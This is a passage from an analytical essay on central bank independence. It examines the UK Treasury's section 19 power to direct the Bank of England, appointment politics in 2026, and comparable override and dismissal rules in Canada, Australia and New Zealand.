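Neither the Bank nor the Treasury conceded much. In his reply of 26 January 2024, *Economic Affairs Committee report*, Bailey (2024) wrote that the Bank's primary objectives were already clear and took precedence over everything else. He pointed to split votes as evidence of open debate, but these came in later years and do not show that there was enough dissent in 2021. He left appointments to the government and did not discuss the five-yearly review, which was for Parliament to arrange. The Treasury saw no need to review appointments and defended the remit's complexity, though the Chancellor at the time, Jeremy Hunt, admitted that it "could probably do better" at simplifying it. The Treasury also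 refused to publish the document that commits taxpayers to covering the Bank's losses on bond purchases, saying its contents were sensitive. Bailey had told the peers that nothing in it would excite people. Lord Bridges compared the two institutions to a policeman at a crash who tells onlookers to move along.

### The inquiry of 2026

On 24 September 2026 the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into whether the framework for the Bank's independence still suits the country 30 years on. The inquiry covers much of what the peers had wanted reviewed every five years, but later committees are not required to repeat it.

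Several of its questions concern accountability. The MPs ask whether the right mechanisms exist both to protect the Bank's independence and to hold it to account, including over appointments. They ask whether monetary policy is too independent of government in any respect, and whether ministers or Parliament have undermined that independence. They also ask whether the Monetary Policy Committee has had a wide enough range of views and experience.

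Written evidence was due by 6 November. In its submission, which the MPs published on 2 December, the Bank accepts that the framework is ultimately for ministers and Parliament to decide, as Financial News reported. The committee seems to have held no hearings in this inquiry by early December.

### Who should choose the Governor

The question about appointments has become urgent because the government may change. The monarch appoints the Governor and deputy governors on the advice of the Prime Minister and Chancellor, and the Chancellor appoints the four external members. Ministers therefore choose eight of the nine rate-setters, and the Bank appoints the ninth, its chief economist, after consulting the Chancellor.

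Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, wants different people in these posts. At its September 2026 conference, its Treasury spokesman, Robert Jenrick, called the Bank a "closed institution" and promised to appoint more people from the private sector in place of academic economists with less experience of the real economy. He argued that this would bring greater diversity of thought. Tucker (2026), in *'Captured by crypto'*, reported the plan and Farage's description of Bailey as "useless, hopeless and failing". Farage has also criticised the Bank's cryptocurrency policies. When an interviewer asked whether he would try to cut a Governor's term short, he did not deny it.

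Andrew Tyrie, a former chair of the Treasury Committee who now sits in the Lords, wants the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to first change the law to give Parliament and the committee a veto over any new Governor. Tyrie has held this view since at least 2012, when he told the Commons that his committee supported a bill by the Labour MP John McDonnell to give Parliament a decisive role in the choice (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Appointment of Governor) Bill Debate*, 2012).

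Jenrick's complaint about narrow thinking resembles the peers' 2023 finding, and a government may lawfully appoint people who share its outlook. His critics worry about motive. Reform's largest donor, Christopher Harborne, made much of his fortune in cryptocurrency, an industry the Bank helps to regulate. Willem Buiter, one of the first members of the Monetary Policy Committee, told Tucker that he would have "little or no confidence" in a Governor whom Reform had appointed. Sir Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, warned that markets would have less trust in anyone whose appointment seemed politically suspect.

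Who makes the appointments depends heavily on when the next election is held. Bailey's eight-year term ends on 15 March 2028, and the election need not take place until August 2029. If Burnham's government is still in office when Bailey's term ends, it will choose a Governor who could serve until 2036. If Reform won an early election and took office before August 2027, all nine seats would fall vacant within one parliament.

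British law already gives the Treasury Committee a veto over one appointment. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the Chancellor needs the committee's consent to appoint the chair of the OBR. Governments have resisted extending this veto to the Bank, partly because a public contest over the Governor could unsettle markets. David Roberts, who chaired the Bank's board, gave the peers a constitutional reason, arguing that judges need an appointments process outside government because they hold it to account, whereas the Bank is part of the executive. The committee once sought a veto over dismissals too, but an MP objected, according to Parallel Parliament, that this could leave a Governor in office as a "lame duck" after losing the government's confidence.

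Tyrie's plan also has a practical weakness, because select committee seats follow party strength in the Commons. Labour MPs hold seven of the Treasury Committee's 11 seats. A Reform government with a Commons majority would probably have a majority on the committee too, so a simple-majority veto would work only if some of its own MPs rebelled. Requiring eight of the 11 votes to approve a Governor would make the veto much stronger, since a governing party with seven seats would need at least one vote from another party. But it would also let a determined opposition keep the post empty.

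## The Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England

Ministers, unlike MPs, can change interest rates, but only in an emergency. Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on monetary policy for up to three months. Apparently no government has ever used this power.

### What section 19 allows

The section, headed *Treasury's reserve powers*, has seven subsections. In plainer words, they provide that:

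1. The Treasury, after consulting the Governor, may by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy. It must be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them.
2. The order may also change the Act's rules on the Monetary Policy Committee where the direction makes this necessary.
3. The Treasury must lay the order before Parliament after making it.
4. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses have approved it.
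5. The 28 days leave out any time when Parliament stands dissolved for an election or prorogued between sessions, and any break of more than four days by either House.
6. The order lapses after three months even if both Houses have approved it.
7. While the order is in force, section 11, which gives the Bank its objective of price stability, has no effect.

The Treasury must consult the Governor before it issues a direction, but the Governor cannot veto it. The section does not require the Treasury to consult in writing, allow any particular length of time or hear from the rest of the Committee.

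The Treasury has to meet both tests, so it could not give a direction in an ordinary recession, even if doing so would serve the public interest, because the circumstances would not be extreme. Parliament did not define "extreme". *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020), a comparison of British and American law, recounts that MPs debating the bill in 1997 asked the responsible minister which economic events of the previous 25 years would have qualified. She thought Black Wednesday, when Britain was forced out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (a system of linked currencies) in 1992, would not have. She thought an event like the Gulf War might have, because of its effect on oil supplies.

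Salib and Skinner read "extreme" as a once-in-a-lifetime emergency. The minister's examples suggest a lower bar, since oil shocks happen more often than that. By her reasoning, the Iran war of 2026 might have come close to qualifying.

The Treasury only has to be "satisfied" that the circumstances pass the tests, and Salib and Skinner expect judges to be reluctant to replace its view with their own. A court could still strike down an order if ministers had an improper purpose, such as making mortgages cheaper before an election.

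Subsection 7 spares the Bank from choosing between the Treasury's direction and its own legal objective, and it makes ministers responsible for the result. But it suspends section 11 even when the order is narrow. If the Treasury directed the Bank only to stop selling government bonds, the Committee would go on setting interest rates, presumably still aiming for 2%, but with no statutory duty to keep prices stable.

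### An order from signature to expiry

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 the Treasury orders the Bank to cut Bank Rate from 4% to 3% and keep it there, and that both Houses of Parliament take a recess from 12 to 21 February.

| Date in 2027 | Day of the 28 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | 1 | The Treasury, having consulted the Governor, signs the order and lays it before Parliament. Section 11 stops applying. |
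| Thursday 11 February | 11 | Both Houses finish business before the recess. |
| 12 to 21 February | Clock stopped | The order stays in force. |
| Monday 22 February | 12 | Both Houses return. |
| Wednesday 10 March | 28 | Last day for both Houses to approve the order. Otherwise it lapses at midnight. |
| Friday 30 April | | The order lapses at midnight even with approval, and section 11 applies again. |

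Without the recess, the last day for approval would have been Sunday 28 February. The count also pauses when only one House is away, so if the Lords did not return until 1 March, the deadline would move to 17 March. Salib and Skinner describe the 28 days as days on which Parliament sits, but the Act also counts ordinary weekends.

MPs would probably not wait for the deadline. According to Salib and Skinner, the Treasury Committee has indicated that it would urgently take evidence from the Chancellor and the Governor and make it available to Parliament. But under subsection 4, an unapproved order runs to the end of the 28 days. If the Commons rejected this one on 3 February, it would still bind the Bank until 10 March unless the Treasury withdrew it.

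The three-month limit keeps running during recesses, while the 28-day count pauses. Suppose both Houses are away from 23 July to 31 August 2027, and from 17 September to 10 October for the party conferences. If the Treasury signed an order on 23 July, the first of the 28 days would be 1 September and the last would be 22 October, the day the three months end. Ministers could therefore direct monetary policy for the full three months without winning a vote in either House. Parliament could return early to debate the order, but section 19 does not require it to.

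### Whether a second order could follow

Section 19 neither forbids a second order nor sets a minimum gap between orders. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, ministers may use a statutory power more than once unless the statute shows a contrary intention. Lawyers could argue over whether the three-month limit shows such an intention.

If Parliament had approved the first order and the emergency was continuing, a second would probably be lawful. The Treasury would again have to consult the Governor, satisfy itself that the circumstances were extreme, and win two more votes. The three-month limit would then require ministers and Parliament to decide afresh whether to continue the override.

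The case is much weaker if Parliament has refused to approve the first order. A Treasury that signed a new order each time the old one lapsed could direct monetary policy indefinitely without winning a vote, and subsection 4 would have no purpose. That would give a court good reason to intervene, but no court has had to rule on the question. Parliament could have closed this gap by requiring advance approval for any second order.

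### The older general power and the crisis power

Before 1998 the Treasury had a much broader power. Section 4 of the Bank of England Act 1946, which nationalised the Bank, lets the Treasury give it any directions that the Treasury thinks necessary in the public interest, after consulting the Governor. The Treasury does not have to show that there is an emergency or publish the direction. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor at the time, told MPs that he expected to publish most directions but might keep one secret in wartime or during serious international tension.

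Until 1998 this power guaranteed that the Chancellor would win any argument with the Bank about interest rates. The 1998 Act excluded monetary policy from the power, and since 2017 the Bank's supervision of individual banks and insurers has been excluded too. The power still covers matters such as banknotes and the custody of gold.

Because the power is so broad, MPs ask the Treasury to use it. In 1953 one wanted the Treasury to make the Bank replace its banknotes faster, so that the new Queen's portrait would be on them by her coronation. In 1995 others wanted the Treasury to force the Governor to testify about the collapse of Barings, a merchant bank. Salib and Skinner infer that a narrow power protects ministers too, because they can more easily tell an angry MP that the decision is not theirs.

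The 1946 power was also hard to use when a Chancellor wanted to use it. In the autumn of 2007 Alistair Darling thought the Bank was too slow to lend to a banking system short of cash, and he asked his officials whether he could force the Governor to act. They advised that it "might be legally possible", but Darling held back because he thought a public row with the Governor would be disastrous during a crisis.

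Parliament responded with a third power, in section 61 of the Financial Services Act 2012. It lets the Chancellor direct the Bank's emergency lending and its handling of failing banks once public money is at risk. When the Bank lends under such a direction, it acts as the Treasury's agent and the Treasury covers any losses. The Treasury Committee had wanted the Chancellor to have a general power in a crisis, in case it required tools nobody had thought of. The Bank wanted a list of specific tools instead, and Parliament agreed.

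| | 1946 Act, section 4 | 1998 Act, section 19 | 2012 Act, section 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Most of the Bank's work, but not monetary policy or the supervision of banks and insurers | Monetary policy | Emergency lending and failing banks |
| Condition | Public interest | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Public money at risk or already committed, with a serious threat to financial stability or a need to protect the public's stake |
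| Publication | No duty | The Treasury lays the order before Parliament | The Treasury lays a copy before Parliament, unless that would harm the public interest |
| Parliamentary vote | None | Both Houses, within 28 days | None |

### Why a missed target is not enough

Missing the inflation target by enough to require an open letter has no legal effect under section 19. The section's tests concern the state of the economy and the need for a direction, not the Bank's record. A war or a financial panic could meet them even with inflation exactly at the 2% target. The Treasury made no order when inflation peaked in October 2022.

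The word "required" also makes the power harder to use, because ministers need an order only if the Bank refuses to take the action an emergency requires. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, the Monetary Policy Committee cut Bank Rate to 0.1% and agreed to buy another £200 billion of bonds. Few would deny that the circumstances were extreme, but the Bank was already acting. The Treasury could justify an order only if it disagreed with the Bank about how to respond to an emergency, and such disagreements are probably much rarer than emergencies.

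Three months is also too short to correct a missed target. Changes in interest rates take longer than that to affect prices, and once the order lapsed, the Committee could reverse the change at its next meeting. Section 19 is better suited to stopping a panic, for example by making the Bank buy bonds, than to controlling inflation.

A government that thinks the Bank is too strict or too lax can change its remit more easily than it can use the power to direct it. The Chancellor can do this by publishing a letter, without an emergency or a vote, and the change lasts until a Chancellor alters it again. *The Bank of England Act* (Rodgers, 1998), the Bank's own account of the law, records that on 12 June 1997 Gordon Brown set an inflation target of 2.5%, replacing the previous government's target of "2.5% or less". The new wording gave the Committee a reason to worry about inflation that was too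 low. In 2013 the Treasury issued a remit acknowledging that large shocks could force a choice between returning inflation to target quickly and keeping output stable. Both changes gave the Committee more room to support the economy without overruling any decision it had made.

The Chancellor cannot use the remit to set a particular interest rate by a particular day or to change how the Bank manages its bonds. The New Economics Foundation's *Slowing bond sales and limiting interest on bank reserves* (2026) puts the cost of the Bank's bond-buying programme at £18 billion a year. It estimates that selling bonds more slowly and limiting the interest paid on commercial banks' reserves would save the Chancellor £5.5 billion of this. If the Bank objected, the Chancellor could not get these savings by redefining price stability. Section 19 would not help much either, because a long-running cost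 to the Treasury is hard to call an extreme economic circumstance. The Chancellor would have to persuade the Bank or get Parliament to pass a new Act.

### Whether an override can protect independence

Salib and Skinner argue that a central bank subject to a narrow legal override may be more independent in practice than one subject to none. Salib is a lawyer at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity.

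Their argument starts from the fact that governments put pressure on central banks whatever the law says, especially in a crisis. If the law provides no formal route, they do it through private meetings and phone calls, as has often happened in the United States. The outcome then depends on how stubborn the central banker is, and the public may not learn of the pressure until someone publishes a memoir decades later. A legal override lets the Governor reply that a Chancellor who wants a different interest rate can sign an order and defend it in Parliament. The order also expires, whereas informal pressure can continue indefinitely.

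This works only if the override is well designed. Salib and Skinner take their standards from Sir Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, who thinks an override should be transparent, open to scrutiny by legislators, limited by clear criteria and rare in practice. Section 19 does well on transparency and rarity. Its criteria are less clear, because it leaves "extreme" undefined and lets the Treasury judge whether the word applies. Parliamentary scrutiny is strong when both Houses are sitting but weak during the August recess.

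The record hardly tests the argument, because nobody appears to have used either power. This is well established for section 19, because an order has to go before Parliament. It is less certain for the 1946 power, which the Treasury could use in secret, although George Osborne said as Chancellor in 2011 that none of his predecessors had used it. Section 19 may have brought disagreements into the open without being used, as Salib and Skinner would expect. Or ministers may not have needed it, because they could rewrite the remit and choose most of the rate-setters.

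A record of a Governor resisting private pressure by telling a Chancellor to use section 19 could settle this, but no such record seems to be public. In October 2016, after Prime Minister Theresa May appeared to criticise the Bank's bond purchases, the Governor, Mark Carney, said that the Bank would not take instruction on its policies from politicians. This fits the theory, but Carney's job security could also explain it, since he had a fixed term and the government could not dismiss him for his views. The European Central Bank is an awkward case for Salib and Skinner, because EU treaties protect its independence and give governments no override. The British experience supports a more modest conclusion, that a narrow override can exist for decades without obvious harm to a central bank's independence.

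### The critics who wanted it used

Richard Murphy, a tax campaigner, thinks section 19 shows that the Bank was never really independent. In Tax Research UK's *Bank of England independence is just a charade* (2020), he repeated his 2015 argument that the Bank is independent only as long as it does what the Treasury wants.

In October 2022, Murphy called on ministers to use the Treasury's power to direct the Bank. Ministers had been telling interviewers that a coming mortgage crisis was not their fault because the Bank set interest rates. Murphy replied in Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates* (2022) that millions of households faced mortgage bills they could not afford, and that if this was not an economic emergency, he was not sure what would be. He argued that ministers had a duty to set rates themselves.

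His legal point has some force. The Treasury judges for itself whether circumstances are extreme, and a court might well have let an order stand. The economic case was weaker. Inflation was about five times the target, and mortgage rates had jumped partly because the government's tax cuts in September had alarmed bond investors. An order to hold down Bank Rate could have alarmed them more. Lenders also price fixed-rate mortgages on what they expect interest rates to be over several years. A three-month order would barely affect those expectations, or might even raise them.

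The Treasury cannot use section 19 quietly or for long, so "charade" is too strong. Parliament could in any case abolish the Bank's independence with an ordinary Act. Nigel Lawson conceded this in 1988 when, as Chancellor, he proposed an independent Bank to Margaret Thatcher. He thought that merely announcing such an Act would damage market confidence enough to deter almost any government.

Murphy's argument about responsibility is stronger. A minister can fairly say in ordinary times that interest rates are up to the Bank, but one who doesn't use the section 19 power in an emergency has made a choice that voters can question.

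The Treasury does not seem to have used section 19 since 2022, and there seems to have been no prominent proposal to use it. Reform UK's plans for the Bank concern appointments, and the terms of reference for the Treasury Committee's 2026 inquiry do not name section 19. Willem Buiter, a former rate-setter, told the journalist Ian Tucker that markets would "react quite violently" if a law limiting the Bank's independence looked likely to pass. Investors could follow such a bill through Parliament for months, but the Treasury could sign a section 19 order before Parliament had debated it.

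## Published overrides in Canada and Australia

The Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy only in extreme economic circumstances, but Canadian and Australian ministers may overrule their central banks after an ordinary disagreement, provided they put the disagreement on the public record. Canada's rule came out of a 1961 dispute in which a finance minister tried to remove the Governor, apparently without telling him what monetary policy the government wanted.

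### The Coyne affair

James Coyne became Governor of the Bank of Canada in January 1955. He kept credit tight to restrain inflation and make Canada less dependent on foreign savings. The economy slowed, and unemployment rose from 3.4% in 1956 to 7.2% in 1961, according to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*. Twenty-nine economists signed a letter in 1960 calling for Coyne's dismissal.

The Conservative government of John Diefenbaker wanted a looser monetary policy but had no legal power to order one. Cabinet could step in only if the Governor vetoed a decision by the Bank's own directors. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, seems to have found this convenient. In 1961 he said the government had "no power over the Bank of Canada" and was not responsible for what it did. Five years earlier, in opposition, he had said a government could not shed that responsibility. Siklos (2008), in *Revisiting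 the Coyne Affair*, quotes both remarks.

Coyne was a difficult colleague. He gave 14 speeches between November 1959 and June 1961, after more than two years without one, and he warned about government deficits in his annual report for 1959. In February 1961 he sent Fleming a programme covering 15 areas of economic policy, and he later made his tax and spending proposals public. The Bank's directors had also raised his pension from $12,000 to $25,000 a year, which looked bad because he had told Canadians to live within their means.

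On 30 May 1961 Fleming asked Coyne to resign, and he refused. In June the government introduced a one-sentence bill declaring the Governor's office vacant. The House of Commons passed it on 7 July without sending it to the committee that normally examined legislation on the Bank, so Coyne had no chance to answer the charges there. He answered them in the Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority. The Senate's banking committee found that he "did not misconduct himself in office" and advised against proceeding with the bill. The full Senate agreed on 13 July. Coyne called this a vindication in *Statement by J. E. Coyne* (1961) and resigned at 5.30 that afternoon, with about six months of his term left.

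Coyne's case to the senators was mostly about procedure. He argued that a Governor held office "during good behaviour", so only Parliament could remove him, and only for proven misconduct. In *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada*, Coyne (1961) accepted that he would have to resign if the government clearly adopted a monetary policy he could not in good conscience carry out, but he said Fleming had never stated such a policy. As far as Coyne could remember, Fleming had never asked him to increase the money supply, and had once complained that it had grown too much. Fleming would not tell Parliament what he had asked for, saying such communications were privileged.

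Coyne, the Governor, was under attack and thought the government wanted a scapegoat. He asked Parliament to give Canadian ministers a power to direct the central bank in writing, like the one British ministers had held since 1946. He reasoned that if ministers could overrule him, they could no longer deny responsibility.

It is less clear whether Coyne's monetary policy was wrong, and Siklos judges the case against him "not proven". Because later revisions changed the output figures a good deal, Siklos reassembled the ones officials had at the time. He also estimated how strongly the Bank adjusted interest rates in response to output and inflation. He concluded that policy was too tight for about two quarters before the Bank reversed course.

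### Canada's directive and the convention of resignation

Louis Rasminsky succeeded Coyne on 24 July 1961. A week later he published the views he had given the government while it was considering him for the job. Rasminsky (1961) wrote that the Bank should ordinarily be responsible for monetary policy. If a serious conflict persisted after long efforts to resolve it, he wrote, the government should be able to instruct the Bank formally and would then be directly responsible for the policy. He added that a Governor who could not in good conscience carry out the policy should resign.

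Parliament put the power into law in 1967. Under section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), it works as follows:

1. The finance minister and the Governor consult regularly on monetary policy, whether or not they disagree.
2. If a difference of opinion emerges anyway, the minister consults the Governor about it and seeks the cabinet's approval for a directive.
3. The minister gives the Governor a written directive "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period". The Bank must comply.
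4. The government publishes the directive at once in the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal. It also lays the directive before Parliament within 15 days, or within the first 15 sitting days if Parliament is away.

The requirement for specific terms addresses Coyne's main complaint, because Fleming could not have used section 14 without saying what he wanted the Bank to do. Section 14 would not have settled the whole quarrel, since a directive on monetary policy cannot stop a Governor from making speeches about taxes. The "specified period" restrains the government less than it suggests, because the Act sets no maximum length.

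The Act does not mention resignation. Siklos notes that Rasminsky's proposal ideally included an expectation that the Governor would resign, but the 1967 law left this out. The expectation survives as a convention. Carmichael, in *The inflation struggle proves the case for the Bank of Canada's independence*, writes that the Governor must accept the order or resign, and MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy* reports that past Governors have signalled they would resign. Under Rasminsky's version, a Governor who thought a directive mistaken but tolerable could stay. In practice, though, a minister would send a directive only after failing to persuade the Governor, who could hardly carry it out without seeming to have given up a firmly held view.

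The Governor's resignation cannot stop a directive, because the Bank must comply whoever leads it. But it makes issuing one harder for the minister, who would have to take over responsibility for interest rates and find a new Governor at the same time. Section 14 requires the government to publish the directive but does not require anyone to publish reasons, so the public would probably learn the Bank's objections from the Governor's resignation statement, which Coyne thought a departing Governor had a duty to make.

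The C.D. Howe Institute's *Don't Take It for Granted* argues for more parliamentary oversight of these directives. According to MNI, the paper proposes shortening the 15-day delay and requiring Parliament to debate a motion. The debate seems the more valuable change, because the *Gazette* already makes the directive public immediately.

### Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act

Australia's override also grew out of a dispute between the government and the central bank. In the early 1930s the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more to fight the Depression. The Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, refused to lend him the money, and the government had no way to overrule it. A 1945 law gave the Treasurer authority over monetary policy, and Parliament kept an override when it created the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) in 1959. William Spooner, speaking for the government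 in the Senate, said the government should overrule the bank "only in circumstances in which the disagreement is brought out before the Parliament". The Citizens Party, a small party that campaigned to keep the power, quotes his speech.

Section 11 of the Parliament of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. The government and an RBA board disagree about whether one of the board's policies is the best one for Australians. The Treasurer and the board must first try to settle the matter between them.
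2. If they fail, the board must immediately give the Treasurer a written statement on the matter.
3. The Treasurer may then make a recommendation to the Governor-General, the monarch's representative, who acts on ministers' advice and may set the RBA's policy by order.
4. The Treasurer tells the board what the policy is and that the government accepts responsibility for it.
5. The board must carry out the policy and, if the order says so, keep doing so for as long as the order is in force.
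6. Within 15 sitting days of telling the board, the Treasurer lays three documents before each House of Parliament: the order, a statement by the government and the board's own statement.

The Treasurer receives the board's statement before deciding whether to go ahead, and knows that Parliament will see it if the order is made. No one on the board has to resign to get its objections published. The Parliament of Australia (1959) included this publication requirement from the start, with the same three documents and the same 15 days.

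Parliament does not have to approve the order, and the Act does not require it to have an end date. The 15 sitting days can take months because the count pauses whenever a House is not sitting. If a Treasurer overruled the RBA just before Parliament rose for an election, the deadline for tabling the board's statement would fall after the vote. In Canada, the *Gazette* would publish the directive during the campaign.

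### The attempt to repeal section 11

In July 2022 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, announced an independent review of the RBA. The review, published in April 2023, made 51 recommendations, including the repeal of the override. The government included the repeal in a bill in November 2023. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2024) to a Senate committee's report on the bill explains that the reviewers saw the power as a risk to independent monetary policy. They pointed to countries where governments had intervened in monetary policy and ended up with higher inflation. But this evidence comes from governments that intervened, and the Australian government had never used section 11 to do so.

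The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* (2024), a later chapter of the same report, records the reviewers' other arguments. Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, said similar countries had no such power. A Treasury official listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union. The list omits Canada and Britain, two of the closest comparisons.

De Brouwer's argument from parliamentary sovereignty was better. Section 11 lets ministers overrule the RBA, but after repeal a government would have to pass a law to do so. A government without a Senate majority would need votes from other parties, which is a much stronger check than having to table documents.

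Ian Macfarlane, Governor from 1996 to 2006, and Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, thought this would work badly. Macfarlane expected a government in a crisis to rush through "hastily put together legislation", and Costello said the new law might not contain the old restrictions. Macfarlane also argued that section 11 protects the RBA from meddling in monthly decisions while preserving the government's authority in rare emergencies. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, by two opposition senators, sets out this case at length.

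Others defended the power. Matt Grudnoff of the Australia Institute, a think tank, said an elected government should prevail over an unelected board in a serious disagreement. His colleague Richard Denniss argued, much as Salib and Skinner do, that without an open override ministers might pressure the board's members in private. Michele Bullock, the current Governor, said she was "agnostic". De Brouwer told a senator that the RBA was independent even with section 11 in force.

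That answer weakens the case for repeal but doesn't defeat it. The reviewers worried that a future government might threaten to use the power, and the good behaviour of past Treasurers doesn't rule that out. But the evidence to the inquiry does not seem to include an example of such a threat, even though Macfarlane and Costello had each spent about ten years in a job where they could have seen one.

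The Coalition, the main opposition alliance, wanted to keep section 11 and to guarantee that existing board members would move to the new board that sets interest rates. Chalmers turned to the Greens for the Senate votes he needed, and their November 2024 deal kept the override. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) repeals only subsection 11(1), and a new section contains a similar duty to keep the government informed. Subsections 2 to 7, which contain the override, remain in force.

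Summaries written while the bill was before Parliament, including the Senate committee's, therefore describe a repeal that never happened. The Act itself can also mislead, because a new section says that members of the monetary policy board are not subject to direction from anyone, including the government. Section 11 still applies, since the new section begins with the words "Subject to this Act".

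### How publicity makes an override costly

| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for an override | A difference of opinion despite regular consultation | Failure to agree on whether a policy best serves Australians |
| Who decides | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | The Governor-General, on ministers' advice |
| How long it lasts | A period stated in the directive, with no maximum | As long as the order stays in force |
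| What the government must publish | The directive | The order and both sides' statements |
| When | At once in the *Gazette*, then in Parliament | In Parliament within 15 sitting days |
| Parliamentary vote | None | None |

Neither country makes it legally difficult to overrule the central bank. A minister with cabinet support could do it within days in Canada, and perhaps in Australia. The consequences should deter ministers. After an override, they can no longer blame the bank for mortgage rates or inflation, their opponents can quote the bank's objections, and investors may demand higher interest on government bonds if they expect more inflation.

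The political harm that publication does to the minister depends on the strength of the minister's case, which is an advantage over the fixed penalty in Lohmann's model of an override. If the bank is plainly making a recession worse, publishing its reasons may do the minister no harm. If the minister wants a boom before an election, a clear statement from the bank could be very damaging.

But publicity works only if somebody reacts to it. Voters may welcome a rate cut and ignore a technical statement about inflation two years ahead, particularly if the bank is already unpopular. Bond investors are more likely to read the statement closely, but they are not accountable to voters and may punish a justified override as well as a bad one.

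### What an unused power can show

No government in Canada or Australia appears to have used its power to override the central bank. The publicity an override would bring may have deterred ministers. Or the powers may be irrelevant, because serious disagreements are rare or ministers have easier ways to get what they want. The central banks may also have quietly complied before a minister had to sign anything.

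Section 11 could easily have gone unused even if publicity deterred nobody, so its disuse is only weak evidence of deterrence. Macfarlane thought the section was meant for a conflict that might arise once or twice a century. If such conflicts arise at random, at an average of one a century, and the government uses the power every time, there is about a 51% chance of seeing no use in the 67 years since Parliament passed the Reserve Bank Act. At an average of two a century, the chance is about 26%.

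The real test has also lasted less than 67 years. The Australian government formally recognised the RBA's independence only in 1996, and over the 30 years since, the same chances are about 74% and 55%. Canada's directive dates from when the country had a fixed exchange rate, which lasted until 1970 and left the Bank of Canada little room for its own monetary policy, so the government had little to disagree with.

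Macfarlane said that senior RBA officials talked about section 11 "a lot" and were very conscious of it, which counts against the override being completely irrelevant in Australia. Officials who keep an override in mind may feel protected by it, or may adjust their decisions to avoid provoking its use. Macfarlane described feeling protected, but a former Governor would be unlikely to volunteer that he had adjusted his decisions to avoid an override.

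In Canada, more evidence suggests that the directive power is irrelevant. When John Crow, then Governor, and the incoming finance minister, Paul Martin, disagreed about inflation targets in the early 1990s, Martin did not issue a directive. Crow's term was ending, and the government chose another Governor. Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability* reports that in May 2022 Pierre Poilievre, then running for the Conservative leadership, said he would fire the Governor over high inflation. He promised to replace the Governor rather than direct the Bank, though campaign promises are a poor guide to what someone would do in office.

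Quiet compliance is the hardest to detect because it leaves no order. The best evidence would come from private records: cabinet papers, letters between minister and Governor, and the bank's staff advice before each decision. If a minister threatened an order and the bank then cut rates against its staff's advice, with no change in the forecasts, that would suggest compliance. If ministers drafted an order but dropped it for fear of the bank's published reply, and the bank held its course, that would suggest deterrence. If the power never came up in the papers from a bitter disagreement, it was probably irrelevant.

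Researchers could also compare rate decisions with staff advice before elections and at other times. If a bank repeatedly set rates below those its staff advised in the months before elections, that would suggest political pressure, although it could not show whether the override was the source. Some concessions would not be failures. A bank that yielded to the government during a deep recession might be acting as the override's designers intended, like the banker in Lohmann's model, but a bank that yielded before an election would not be.

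## Dismissal of central bankers in New Zealand and the United States

Canada and Australia let ministers overrule the central bank, but neither treats a missed target as a reason to dismiss the Governor. New Zealand's 1989 law made the Governor solely answerable for inflation and let the government dismiss the Governor for inadequate performance. American law gives the president no power over interest rates and lets him remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board only "for cause". Since August 2025 President Donald Trump has tried to fire one member, Lisa Cook, over her mortgages, and has pressed another, Jerome Powell, to leave over a building renovation.

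### One Governor and one agreement

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 gave the central bank a single monetary policy objective, stable prices, and no rate-setting committee. It worked like this:

1. The finance minister and the Governor agreed on a numerical inflation target and published it in a Policy Targets Agreement.
2. The Governor alone decided how to meet it. The government could substitute a different objective, but only by a public order lasting up to a year at a time.
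3. The non-executive directors on the Bank's board kept the Governor's performance under review and could recommend dismissal.
4. On the minister's advice, the Governor-General could remove a Governor whose performance in meeting the target had been inadequate.

The Governor could miss the target and keep the job, although people often describe this as a rule that any miss meant dismissal. "Inadequate" describes the Governor's conduct, and the agreement excused misses caused by certain shocks, such as changes in indirect taxes.

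Carl Walsh had proposed fining central bankers in proportion to inflation. In a 1995 paper on the New Zealand law, he argued that a threat of dismissal could have much the same effect. New Zealand had considered linking the Governor's pay to inflation, but the idea failed because it would have looked bad to pay the Governor a bonus while people were losing their jobs.

### The misses of 1995 and 1996

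Don Brash, Governor from 1988 to 2002, had agreed to keep inflation between 0% and 2%. The agreement relied on underlying inflation, which left out items such as the direct effect of higher mortgage rates. By 1995 the economy was growing fast, and underlying inflation reached 2.2% in the year to June, while overall consumer prices rose by 4.6%. Underlying inflation went above 2% again in 1996. The Bank calculated this measure itself, so Brash's job depended on a figure produced by the institution he ran.

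The non-executive directors reviewed the misses and reported to the minister that Brash's performance had not been inadequate, and the government kept him in office. The directors concluded that the overshoots were small and that the Bank had acted reasonably on what it knew at the time.

This was surely the right decision, because nobody can measure or control inflation to within a fifth of a percentage point. But the directors were less independent than they could have been, because Brash chaired their board. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who reviewed New Zealand's monetary policy for the government in 2001, recommended a non-executive chair, and the law later changed to require one.

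Svensson's review also exposed a weakness in dismissal rules triggered by a missed target. He judged that the Bank had departed significantly from best international practice between mid-1997 and March 1999, when it steered by an index that combined interest rates with the exchange rate. Because inflation stayed roughly within its band during those years, the directors did not have to consider Brash's job, as they had after a trivial miss in 1995, even though this error of judgement was much more serious.

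Politicians loosened the target before anyone was dismissed for missing it. After the 1996 election, a new coalition government and Brash agreed on a band of 0% to 3%, which would have been wide enough to include both misses. A 2002 agreement raised the bottom of the band to 1%.

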